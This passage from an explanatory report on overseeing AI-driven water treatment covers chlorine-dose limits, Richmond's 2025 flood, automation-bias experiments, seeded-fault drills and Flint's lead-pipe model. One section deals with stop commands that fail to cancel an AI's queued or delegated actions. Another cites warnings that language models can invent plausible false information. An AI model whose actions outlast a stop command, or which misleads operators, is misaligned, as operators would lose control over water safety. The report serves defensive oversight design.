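(The EPA's table has no row for 0.5, so 43 comes from the row for 0.6, the stricter of its two neighbours.)

A CT of 30 gives about 0.7-log inactivation, which leaves roughly one parasite in five able to infect someone, compared with fewer than one in twenty at the normal dose. Customers won't necessarily fall ill, since the river may carry few parasites that day and the filters remove most of them. But the utility has lost a layer of protection that the rules require, and it may not know how many parasites were in the water.

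The failed dose is still more than twice the federal minimum of 0.2 milligrams per litre, so an alarm set at that minimum would not sound. The utility has to derive its alarm level from CT and recalculate it when the weather changes. At 5 °C the required CT for a residual of 1.0 rises to 60, which the normal dose would only just meet.

### Water that has already passed the dosing point

If the operator corrects the dose 50 minutes after it fell, the correction affects only the water that arrives from then on. Another 833 cubic metres have already received too little chlorine and will begin to reach customers 40 minutes later. The control-room screen will show a normal setpoint of 1.0 the whole time, so the operator could easily believe that the problem is over.

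For this reason, "act" in the time test has to mean dealing with the water already in the tank. Closing the outlet keeps that water there, but the operator has to close it within 60 minutes, before most of the water leaves, rather than within 90. This leaves the staffed shift 10 minutes to spare instead of 40. After 60 minutes, the operator has to close a valve further along the main.

The operator could also add chlorine at a second dosing point beyond the tank, or give the weak chlorine longer to work. At 0.5 milligrams per litre, the water needs 86 minutes of contact, which the operator can achieve by cutting the flow by about 30% if the chlorine doesn't decay further. Holding back or slowing the water draws on what is stored in the network, so staff need to know in advance how many hours that will last. If the water has already gone out, the remaining protection is to warn the public.

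### Acting without approval: Richmond, 2025

In January 2025, Richmond, Virginia, lost its water supply after a short power cut. The case involved no AI, but it is a strong argument for letting some equipment act without human approval.

A winter storm cut the power to the city's treatment plant at about 5:45 a.m. on 6 January. The plant had two power feeds but was running on one of them, and the automatic switch to the other failed. The outage lasted about 80 minutes, according to *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025), which the engineering firm Short Elliott Hendrickson wrote for the state. Water continued to flow by gravity through the filters and into an underground tank. The pumps that would have emptied the tank had no power, so it overflowed into the rooms that housed the pumps and electrical equipment. Battery-powered controls should have closed the filter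 valves and stopped the flow, but they also failed.

The operators had only minutes to act. HNTB, a consultant to the city, found that the water was two to three feet deep in places in less than 12 minutes, according to The Richmonder's *Final water report released; city estimates the crisis will cost $5 million*. HNTB's preliminary report had estimated at least six feet within 10 minutes, according to Axios' *2 power outages, massive early flooding and more takeaways* (2025). Even by the slower estimate, staff took more than six times as long to restore the power as the water took to flood the rooms.

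SEH's *Root Cause Analysis* (2025) explains that the plant had a checklist for this kind of flood and that staff followed it exactly. The checklist called for portable pumps, which could remove about 1,700 gallons a minute while 42,000 gallons a minute poured in. It didn't mention the filter valves, and SEH found that closing them by hand was not feasible once the gallery had flooded.

The plant stopped producing water that morning. It serves more than 250,000 people, and neighbouring counties buy water from it. The city told customers to boil their water from that afternoon until 11 January.

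The Virginia Department of Health's *Notice of Alleged Violation* (2025) blamed the city's preparation for the crisis, which it called "completely avoidable," and noted that the three operators on shift had no electrician or maintenance specialist with them. The generators didn't help because someone had to transfer the plant to them by hand. SEH concluded that the crisis happened because the utility had failed to test the battery system. The batteries weren't on the maintenance schedule, even though valve controls had lost power in 2021 and 2022 and caused smaller floods. SEH recommended that the control system close all the relevant valves whenever power fails and that the generators take over automatically.

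Closing those valves required no human judgement. The time test rules out a manual response, and a request for approval would have lost more minutes. But the plant already had two automatic devices for this emergency, and both failed, so the Richmond case supports using automatic equipment that staff test regularly. It does not support using AI instead of a simple valve that closes when it loses power, because the AI would have depended on the same network and sensors that failed that day.

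The plant now switches automatically to its second power feed and then to generators, according to WTVR's *One year after water crisis, major culture shift at Richmond DPU*. Some of the city's pump stations still depend on people. On 2 November 2026, a car hit a utility pole and cut power to two of them. Crews connected a generator by hand, and pressure returned to normal within a couple of hours, according to WTVR's *After 2025 crisis, brief water disruption shows backup power in Richmond*. The utility said pressure stayed at about 20 pounds per square inch, the state minimum, as reported in WTVR's *Water pressure returning in parts of Richmond after vehicle hits utility pole*. The manual response was just fast enough because a pressure zone loses water more slowly than a basement floods.

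### What a person needs in order to intervene

Where the time test does leave room for a person, that person needs six things. Richmond's operators lacked several of them.

- **Information independent of the AI.** The operator needs a second reading that doesn't come from the AI's own sensor. In Richmond, the electrical switchgear's alarms no longer reached the control room, and SEH found that SCADA data were incorrect until midnight.
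- **Understanding.** The operator has to know what the AI is trying to do, where it tends to fail and what will happen to the water next. HNTB's final report, as the City of Richmond (2025) summarised it, cited inadequate training and a lack of comprehensive operating procedures.
- **Authority.** The person on shift at 3 a.m. must be able to stop the AI, and the flow of water, without finding a manager first. Richmond's checklist told staff to notify the superintendent if the pumps couldn't cope, and by then the equipment would have been under water.
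- **Time.** This includes freedom from other tasks. An operator who is out taking samples can't answer an alarm as fast as the plan assumes.
- **Working controls.** Virginia requires that pumps and chemical feeders under automated control can also run independently by hand, according to the Virginia Department of Health. An AI supplier's software shouldn't be the only way to change the dose.
- **A reason to use them.** Operators hesitate if the utility judges them on chemical costs, or if the last person to shut down the plant over a false alarm got the blame.

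Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) reduce the conditions for effective oversight to four in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The overseer must have enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Authority, time and working controls contribute to causal power, while information and understanding contribute to knowledge.

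The other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, match the list of six less closely. Self-control is the ability to direct one's own actions, which exhaustion or panic can prevent, and nothing in the list covers it. A utility should address it by reviewing shift lengths and who works alone at night. Having fitting intentions is also different from having a reason to act. An operator can sincerely want to protect customers and still keep quiet because speaking up has had bad consequences before, so managers have to fix the incentives as well as choose conscientious people.

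Sterz and colleagues derived their conditions from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science and didn't measure them in a control room. Their account is still useful for an audit because they consider all the conditions necessary. For example, a well-trained, well-informed operator can't oversee a system if the valve they need to intervene is broken.

### Hard limits

A hard limit is a value that the controller refuses to cross, whatever the AI sends it. The chlorine calculation supplies one. With 60 minutes of contact at 10 °C and pH 7.5, the water needs about 0.73 milligrams per litre at the outlet, so the example utility might set the floor at 0.8. That number is too low when demand is high. At 1,500 cubic metres an hour the contact time is 40 minutes and the water needs about 1.15, so the controller should recalculate the floor as flow and temperature change:

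minimum chlorine = required CT ÷ contact time

The utility also needs a maximum dose and a limit on how far the AI can move the dose from a fixed baseline in a day. Engineers should put these limits in the controller that runs the dosing pump, outside the AI software, so that an update to the model can't change them.

CISA and its partners recommend setting safe operating bounds for devices and recording what a known good state looks like. They say that as a utility gains experience, its software thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns. Anomaly detection is useful alongside a fixed minimum but is a poor replacement for it. If chlorine drifts down a little every week, software that learns from recent data may start to classify the low level as normal.

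### Independent sensors and alarms

Even when the setpoint is within its limit, the water may not receive the dose, because the pump may have lost suction or the sensor may be reading high. Where AI changes control logic directly, CISA and its partners suggest using readings from alternative sensors to determine when a person steps in. They also recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature, voltage and their own senses. At a treatment plant, the obvious checks are a second chlorine analyser and a hand-held test.

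Three analysers are better still if a valve is going to close automatically, because a false closure interrupts the supply and could leave firefighters short of water. Suppose each analyser wrongly reads low in 1% of its checks and makes 288 checks a day. If one analyser controlled the valve, it would close wrongly almost three times a day. If two out of three had to agree, the chance of a false closure at any check would be:

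3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That comes to about one false closure every 12 days, which is still too many. The utility can make false closures rarer by requiring the low readings to persist for 15 minutes, but this uses up 15 minutes of the time available under the time test. The calculation also assumes that the analysers fail independently, but if all three share a sample pipe, one blockage can affect them all.

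The same arithmetic determines whether operators can trust an alarm. A single analyser with a 1% error rate would produce about 1,050 false alarms a year. If real dosing faults happened four times a year, only about one alarm in 260 would be genuine, and an operator might understandably silence the next one. Requiring two analysers to agree would raise this to roughly one in nine. CISA and its partners say utilities should compare false alarms with the base rate of true ones, and warn that alarm errors distract operators and lead to further mistakes. In their worked example, a fictional project to predict generator failures, erroneous alarms have to be rare and give staff enough context to act on them, but they don't specify an acceptable rate.

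### Handover and manual drills

An AI is most likely to need help in unusual conditions, such as a river flood or a failed sensor. If it switches off only then, the operator has to take over in difficult conditions without knowing what the software was doing. In a good handover, the AI stops earlier, when its inputs disagree or the raw water is unlike anything in its training data, and conventional control immediately takes over and sets the dose in fixed proportion to the flow. The operator then sees the current dose, the last dose a person approved, the reason for the handover and anything the AI had scheduled. The next shift needs the same information, or someone may switch the AI back on without knowing why a colleague turned it off.

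CISA and its partners support most of this. They advise utilities to set thresholds for defaulting to non-AI systems, to have a failsafe that reverts to traditional automation or manual control, and to write down how to bypass or replace the AI. They also want logs to identify the AI separately from any human user. This lets an investigator tell which doses the AI set and which the operator set.

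Staff can lose the skill to run the plant by hand if they never have to. The guidance recognises this risk and recommends training to maintain manual skills, but doesn't specify how often staff should practise. Richmond had a written schedule of a tabletop exercise every year, an operational exercise at least every three years and a full-scale exercise at least every five. Yet SEH found that a number of staff didn't know the emergency documents existed. SEH's remedy includes having managers and operators confirm in writing that they have reviewed the plan, but this doesn't show that they can carry it out.

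Neighbouring Chesterfield County, which buys water from Richmond, did better that morning and kept its pressure. Its staff saw pressure fluctuating elsewhere before they knew about the flood. George Hayes, then the county's utilities director, said they decided within seconds to cut the connection and finished within minutes, using procedures they "regularly practice" (reported in Richmond Magazine's *Untapped*). Hayes was describing his own department, and Chesterfield also had other sources of water.

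The example utility could have every shift run on the fallback for a few hours each month, and time how long staff take to notice a simulated fault and close the outlet. Until it does, the 50 minutes allowed for this in the time test is a guess. If staff took 70 minutes during a real fault, badly dosed water would already be leaving the tank when they closed the outlet.

### A stop command that reaches queued tasks

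Stopping an AI program may not stop the actions it has already started. It may have scheduled a pump to start at 2 a.m., sent a work order to a contractor, or passed part of a job to another agent. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of a payment, which may still go through if the agent is stopped after sending the instruction to another system. The article also describes August 2026 guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, under which emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers that run their models.

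In a water plant, a full stop takes several steps. The operator needs a single command that starts them all:

1. The control system withdraws the AI's permission to send commands, so that it rejects anything still on its way.
2. It cancels queued and delegated tasks, including those in other systems.
3. Conventional control takes over the pumps and valves at settings that staff have agreed in advance. Chlorine dosing continues.
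4. The operator checks the actual equipment and the chlorine level, using instruments that don't depend on the AI.
5. The AI stays off until a named person restores its permission, and it doesn't resume the old queue.

The fourth step matters because an "AI stopped" message only confirms that the program has closed. Staff also have to look for commands the AI completed before the stop, such as opening a valve ten minutes earlier, and reverse them separately.

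In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill to test whether an AI agent stops when told to. Staff give a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a supplier message and an account update that are still pending, and withdraw its permission halfway through. They then check independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. He wrote about broadband networks first, then applied the argument to water utilities in *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, published in Water Online. Both are opinion columns, but the drill is cheap and a utility can demand it from a supplier before signing a contract.

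The joint guidance advises utilities to specify in their contracts when they can disable AI features, and to keep that control with the operator, but it doesn't address tasks the AI has already queued. A utility that relies on the guidance alone could end up with an off switch that disables the AI without cancelling a pump start it had scheduled for 2 a.m.

### Language models and safety decisions

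CISA and its partners write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information that misleads the people in charge. They say language models typically belong in business systems, possibly working on data exported from the control network, while predictive models are the usual choice closer to the equipment.

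The warning is a reason not to let an agent built on a language model choose a chlorine dose or decide whether to override a low-chlorine alarm. Giving the agent a calculator may fix its arithmetic, but it could still choose the wrong tank volume or overlook that the water has turned cold. The warning doesn't rule out the statistical models that set doses at K-water's plants, although the general doubts about reliability apply to those too.

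A chatbot that advises a lone operator, like the one for small well-water systems in Georgia, is a harder case because the operator still makes the decision. If a utility allows such a tool, it should keep the CT calculation in ordinary software that always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and require the operator to check any suggested dose against that calculation before adjusting the pump.

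## Testing whether human overseers catch the system's errors

An operator can have the information, authority and time to correct an AI system and still not notice its errors. Psychologists were studying this problem long before utilities used machine learning, and they have usually done so by asking people to watch a machine that mostly works and counting how many of its failures they miss.

### Experiments on watching automation

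Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, either high or low, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine stayed constant were much worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied, which the researchers attributed to complacency. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whatever the reliability.

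A treatment-plant operator is usually in the worse of the two positions, because the AI behaves much the same from day to day and the operator also has samples to take and calls to answer. The experiment suggests that asking someone to monitor the AI alongside other work is a weak form of supervision, and that a test in a quiet training room will overstate how well staff catch errors.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored it and recommended actions. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, 80 students each dealt with 100 events, and half of the students had the computer's help. The computer gave no information about six of the events and gave wrong instructions on another six.

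Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), even though the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right and the computer was not always right. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

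The students relied on the computer too much even though they underestimated its accuracy, which they put at about 82% when the true figure was 94%. Telling operators that the AI makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent overreliance. The computer also raised the students' overall score from about 84 correct responses to 89. A utility that looked only at average performance would call this a success and miss the new kind of error, which in drinking water supply could matter more than all the small improvements.

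*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, finds complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, so the problem isn't limited to students. It concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and that teams are affected too. Article 14 of the AI Act expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness is mainly what training can provide, so it may not prevent the bias.

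Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This finding comes from a later analysis, and the explanation may simply be that careful pilots feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing warning signs that had never appeared, so utilities should check the logs as well as ask operators what they saw.

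### Recent experiments with AI advice

The experiment with the setting most like a water plant is in *Managing the unexpected* (2025). Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues built a control-room simulator of a formaldehyde plant and recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. One group had ordinary alarms, a second had minor alarms filtered out, a third also had procedures on screen, and a fourth had all of these features plus AI decision support. Everyone faced three equipment failures, one of which set off a flood of alarms. Filtering made little difference in the two simpler failures. During the alarm flood, people with filtered alarms adjusted the cooling less precisely but were less likely to let the reactor overheat.

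Those failures were in the plant's equipment, so the experiment tests how people handle alarms rather than whether they catch bad advice. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reports that AI support in a simulated control room reduced operators' perceived workload and improved their awareness of the situation. Both results are welcome, but the work can feel lighter to an operator because the AI is doing the checking.

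The best data on whether people catch wrong advice come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
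|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half right when the AI's rating was wrong. The ten correct ratings at the start resemble the months when a dosing system works well and operators get used to it.

Explanations may not help overseers catch errors much either. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that physicians often kept or worsened their diagnosis after seeing a misleading AI answer, and that showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. The estimates are very imprecise, but a utility should ask for evidence if a supplier claims that explanations will help operators catch mistakes.

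Two experiments offer some hope that people can avoid following an AI's mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two likeliest answers made them much more accurate on the 46 questions it had got right, but had no significant benefit on the 76 it had got wrong. This gap didn't appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) had US military cadets and members of the public make an identification before they saw the AI's advice. They switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of cases in one group and 9.0% in the other. These rates are far below the 65% in Skitka's experiment. Committing to an answer first may be one reason, but the tasks and the ways of counting differ too much to be sure.

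*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the person make an independent judgement before seeing the system's recommendation. At the example utility, an operator could estimate the dose from the flow, the temperature and a hand-held chlorine test before opening the AI's proposal. This is practical for the few changes that need prior approval, but not for 288 resets a day.

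The radiologists and cadets judged from an image or a description, whereas a plant operator can measure the chlorine. Operators may therefore catch more errors than these figures suggest when a measurement would expose the error, and fewer at four in the morning when nothing has prompted them to measure. The experiments are good evidence that people miss errors, but a utility can't use them to estimate how many its own staff will miss.

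### Bainbridge and the loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this problem may get worse as automation improves. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, but they still rely on people for the tasks they can't automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation because conditions are unusual. People develop that skill by controlling the process themselves, which the automation now does for them.

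The operator also has to take over without knowing how the water has been behaving, and the automation may have hidden the fault. If a dosing pump slowly loses capacity, a controller can keep speeding it up, so the chlorine level looks normal until the pump can't go any faster.

Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant still have the skills they learned running it by hand, but their successors won't. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they get the least practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a similar pattern among software developers who oversee AI coding agents. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. An operator might similarly assume that any dose within the limits is safe.

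Bainbridge was writing about process plants, so her argument applies directly to water treatment. She doesn't say how quickly operators lose the skill. A utility can find out by comparing operators who once ran the plant by hand with those who joined after the AI was installed.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

If people miss so many errors, a rule requiring human oversight could do harm by making a bad system look safe. Green (2021) makes this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 policies, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms, but he argues that most of the research shows they can't do so reliably. Agencies then feel safe adopting tools they should have questioned, and they and their suppliers can blame the junior employee who approved the output, such as the operator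 at the example utility who clicked "accept" on a dose at 3 a.m.

Green doesn't want to abandon human oversight or ban algorithms. He wants institutions to decide whether an algorithm should be in use at all, in two stages:

1. The agency justifies the algorithm in writing. It has to present evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If the algorithm is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, the agency doesn't use it, whoever is watching.
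2. The agency publishes the justification, and can't use the algorithm until it has passed a public, democratic review.

The best reply is that the research shows oversight failing under particular conditions, which utilities can change. In the 1993 experiment, people who had no other task caught failures very well. Errors are also harder to catch in Green's main examples than in chlorine dosing. A judge has no quick way to tell whether a defendant's risk score is wrong, but a plant operator can check the dosing with a second analyser. If a utility keeps the AI but removes the overseer, it has the same errors and nobody to catch them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which cites Green, proposes a framework for making oversight effective.

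This reply shows that oversight can work, but Green's demand for evidence that it works at a particular plant on a particular shift is still justified. A utility shouldn't count an operator as a safeguard until it has measured how many errors operators catch. Requiring public approval is reasonable for a score that helps decide which households to disconnect, but it would be too slow for every update to a dosing model. The drinking-water regulator could review the test results for those updates instead.

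### Why rare errors are hard to catch

The example utility's AI makes 2,016 dose settings a week. Suppose 1 in 1,000 is unsafe, which is about two a week, and that an operator reviews them all. The operator flags 80% of the unsafe settings and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones:

| | Settings a week | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Safe | 2,014.0 | 40.3 | 1,973.7 |
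| Total | 2,016.0 | 41.9 | 1,974.1 |

share of flags that are right = 1.6 ÷ 41.9 ≈ 4%

This operator is better than most of the people in the experiments, yet about 25 of every 26 flags are false alarms. Checking every flag with a 15-minute chlorine test would take more than ten hours a week. After a month or two, the operator would probably start flagging only the most obvious cases and miss more of the less obvious ones.

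As the AI improves, a smaller share of the operator's flags are correct. If only 1 setting in 10,000 were unsafe, the same operator would be right about 1 flag in 250. The water would be safer overall, but the operator would have even less reason to take a flag seriously.

The utility can improve the odds by asking operators to review only the settings outside a fixed range. Suppose the range sends them 40 settings a week, including nine-tenths of the unsafe ones, and their accuracy stays the same:

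| | All settings reviewed | Only out-of-range settings reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Settings to review each week | 2,016 | 40 |
| Unsafe settings flagged | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Safe settings flagged | 40.3 | 0.8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4% | 66% |
| Unsafe settings that nobody flags | 0.4 | 0.6 |

At two minutes each, the reviews take 80 minutes a week, and most flags are now worth acting on. Out-of-range settings look odd even when they are safe, so operators might wrongly flag more of them. If they flagged 10% of the safe settings instead of 2%, about 28% of flags would be correct, which is still seven times the earlier share.

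The last row shows that slightly more unsafe settings get through, because one in ten falls inside the range, where no one checks it. To make up for this, operators would have to catch 89% of the unsafe settings they do see, up from 80%. That seems achievable with so few settings to check, but the assumption needs testing. The independent analysers are needed to catch unsafe settings inside the range.

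### What a low override rate can't tell you

A low override rate does not prove that the AI works, as a supplier may claim, or that operators trust it, as a manager may claim. Suppose the system chooses 2,016 settings a week and, on average, two are unsafe. A perfect operator would override about 0.1% of the settings, only two more a week than an operator who accepts everything. In about one week in eight, there would be no unsafe settings, and the two operators' records would look the same.

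A high override rate isn't reassuring either. If the operator in the first table overrode every flagged setting, they would change about 42 doses a week, 40 of which would have been fine.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests auditing a sample of the outputs that people agreed with, to check for rubber-stamping. Such an audit can show whether operators spent any time on a decision or opened the relevant screen, but it is a poor way to find errors they missed. Among the 1,974 settings that the operator didn't flag, 0.4 are unsafe on average, so an auditor who checked 100 of them every week would find an unsafe one about once a year. To learn whether operators catch errors, the utility needs a larger number of errors in known locations.

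### Running seeded-fault tests

A seeded fault is a known error that the utility places in a simulator or in replayed data to see whether staff notice it. Aviation has also relied on simulation. *AIRHILT* (2025), which describes a test environment for detecting conflicts between aircraft, notes that dangerous events are too rare in real data and that experts have to help construct them. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, assess AI agents with the regulator-certified simulator exercises that trainee controllers have to pass. The exercises test the AI rather than its overseers, but a water regulator could also adopt a common set of exercises.

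There doesn't seem to be an accepted standard for the number or timing of seeded faults in a water plant. The following plan would suit the example utility:

1. **Choose 30 faults.** In half of them the AI gives bad advice, such as a dose suited to 10 °C when the water is at 5 °C. In the other half it stays silent, for example when the main analyser reads 1.0 milligrams per litre and a hand-held test would give 0.5. Skitka's experiment shows why the utility needs both: people follow wrong prompts and also miss events when there is no prompt.
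2. **Run all 30 before the AI takes control, then two or three a month.** That comes to about 30 a year. The utility should repeat the full set after a major software update.
3. **Cover every kind of shift.** Half the tests take place by day and half at night, with some at weekends, near a handover and when someone is working alone. A random draw sets the dates so that staff can't predict them.
4. **Include ordinary recordings with no fault.** Otherwise, an operator who flags everything gets a perfect score. There should be at least twice as many of these as faulty ones.
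5. **Keep the test away from the plant.** The operator watches the replay on a separate workstation that can't send commands, while a colleague covers the real controls. A supervisor ends the test if a real alarm sounds, and keeps the test data out of compliance records and out of the AI's training data.
6. **Give the operator something else to do.** Sample sheets and phone calls are enough to avoid the ideal conditions in which people monitor best.
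7. **Score against the clock.** A catch counts only if the operator identifies the problem and takes the right action within the time limit. For low chlorine at the example utility, that means closing the tank's outlet within 60 minutes.

The logs should record when the operator opened a screen, acknowledged an alarm and took the first action. Amazu and colleagues used similar measures and note that plants usually store such data but rarely analyse them. A long string of acknowledged alarms, for instance, can mean that an operator failed to pick out the critical one.

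Operators will know they are being tested, so they will probably perform better than they do every day. A utility should still run the test outside the live control room. Inserting false readings there would be more realistic, but it could lead someone to change a real dose or dismiss a real alarm as another drill.

Regular test faults may also keep overseers more alert, just as people stayed more alert in the 1993 experiment when the automation's reliability varied. That would be a benefit, but the measured catch rate would then hold only while the tests continued.

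### Reading 24 catches out of 30

Suppose the operators catch 24 of the 30 faults. That is 80%, but 30 tests are too few to fix the true rate precisely. The 95% interval, calculated by a standard method called the Wilson interval, runs from about 63% to 90%. The same 80% would mean less after fewer tests and more after a larger number:

| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
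| 24 of 30 | 63% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

The AI makes about 105 unsafe settings a year. If operators reviewed them all, they would miss about 10 at a 90% catch rate and 39 at 63%. A utility that needs to catch at least half of the errors can accept a test result of 24 out of 30. A utility that has promised its regulator 90% can't claim to have met the target with that result, and even 30 out of 30 would put the lower end of the interval at 89%.

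Splitting the results by shift or by operator makes them less certain. Suppose operators caught 14 of 15 faults by day and 10 of 15 at night. The confidence intervals, 70% to 99% and 42% to 85%, overlap, so the difference could be chance. Running more night tests before relying on the night shift would still be sensible. With ten operators, each would see only three faults a year, far too few to judge anyone. Disciplining staff over their individual results would also teach them to flag everything.

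If the catch rate is too low, research on automation bias suggests that more training may not be the most effective response. The utility could instead narrow the range in which the AI acts alone or add an independent check. Suppose operators miss 20% of faults and an automatic check misses 10%. Both would miss the same fault only 2% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but as much as 10% of the time if both depend on the same faulty sensor.

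### When people set aside a good ranking: lead pipes in Flint

Overseers can also reject correct output. This happened in Flint, Michigan, where the city stopped using a model that predicted which homes had lead pipes.

In April 2014 Flint began taking its water from the Flint River without proper corrosion control, and lead got into the tap water from the service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the main. Officials dismissed residents' complaints for a long time. When the city set up the FAST Start programme in 2016 to replace the lines, it didn't know which homes had lead ones. Its records were old maps and more than 100,000 index cards. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) reports that a quarter of the homes listed as having copper lines turned out to have another material in at least part of the line.

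Abernethy and colleagues built the model from the records, water tests and data on the city's 55,893 land parcels. A machine-learning program estimated the probability that each home had a hazardous line, meaning one made of lead or galvanised steel. A second statistical layer adjusted the estimates by area, using data from the rest of the city to inform estimates for neighbourhoods with few known pipes. A home's age, value and location were the most informative features.

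The early data were misleading because crews had started with the homes most likely to have lead. The team therefore asked for inspections across the city by "hydrovac", a truck that exposes a pipe with a jet of water and a vacuum hose. An inspection cost about $250, while conventional digging wasted $2,500 if the line was safe. The model selected the homes whose inspection would most improve its predictions, was updated with the results, and then recommended replacing lines at the homes most likely to have lead. Its predictions were correct for 91.6% of the 1,606 homes that the team had held back for testing.

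The share of digs that found hazardous pipes changed sharply from one period to the next:

| Period | Homes checked | Hazardous lines found | Share | How the city chose homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, March 2016 | 36 | 33 | 92% | Known risk factors |
| First results, September 2016 | 171 | 165 | 96% | Known risk factors |
| Total to the end of 2017 | 8,833 | 6,228 | 71% | Model and other criteria |
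| 2018, to mid-December | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% | All wards, whole blocks |
| 2019 | – | – | Close to the level before 2018 | Model again |

The totals for 2017 and 2018 come from *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (Route Fifty, 2019), republished from The Atlantic. The comparison for 2019 comes from *Getting the Lead Out* (2020) by Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, who were among the model's creators.

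The city stopped using the model when it hired AECOM, an engineering firm, on a $5 million contract. The firm signed on 28 December 2017, after the previous manager's contract ended, so the two teams never overlapped. Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, said in a court declaration that he sent AECOM's project manager five emails between January and May 2018 and got no reply. The project manager told the reporter that the firm had only a map of the city, while Schwartz said his team had offered a score for every address.

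There were also political reasons. Mayor Karen Weaver wanted work in every ward and at every house on the selected blocks, because residents complained when crews did a neighbour's house and skipped theirs. The project manager doubted that people would trust a computer model's prediction that their pipes were safe. Then crews found lead in some lines that had looked like copper in hydrovac inspections, and the mayor switched to full excavation, which cost at least $2,500 a home.

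The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was suing the city over the programme, argued that the programme was no longer focused on removing lead. Michigan, which was paying for the work, said it would suspend reimbursements. The city agreed to return to the model in early 2019. Water Online (2019) quotes a resident, Arthur Woodson, who told the city council, "They should've been using the model."

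The fall from 71% to 15% overstates the model's contribution. Crews had already replaced thousands of lines in the worst areas, and the city had fewer hazardous lines than early estimates suggested. Digging at every house would have lowered the share even if someone had consulted the model first. Abernethy and colleagues also acknowledge that their model had less influence on which homes got new pipes than on which got inspections. Using risk factors alone, the first crews found lead in more than nine out of ten homes, so some of the success in 2016 and 2017 came from sensible human choices.

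The better evidence comes from comparing the same firm's work across different parts of the city in 2018. From January to August it dug at 163 homes in the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted a lot of lead, and found it at 156 of them (96%). In the Second Ward it dug at 1,220 homes and found lead at 46 (4%). Webb and colleagues report that the firm made 417 excavations in one voting precinct where the model had predicted that 14% would find lead, and almost none did. In another precinct, where the model predicted 89%, the firm didn't dig at all. Depletion can't explain this pattern, because lead remained in the areas that crews passed over.

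Webb and colleagues calculate the cost of removing each hazardous line from the share of successful digs, at $5,000 for a replacement and $3,000 for a dig that finds a safe pipe:

cost per hazardous line = 5,000 + 3,000 × (1 ÷ share − 1)

The cost is about $6,200 at 71% and $22,000 at 15%. The delay mattered more than the money for families still drinking water from lead pipes, since Schwartz estimated that between 4,964 and 6,119 homes still had hazardous lines.

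The mayor's aim was still legitimate. Households with copper pipes learned that they were safe, and the 46 homes in the Second Ward might have waited much longer under the model's ranking. But the city could have met both goals by starting with the homes the model ranked highest and visiting the rest afterwards. The city's own results were also a warning, because fewer than 20% of digs succeeded in every month of 2018. A utility that sets aside an AI's ranking should write down the results it expects and compare them with the first month's digs.

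## How operators and field crews report problems

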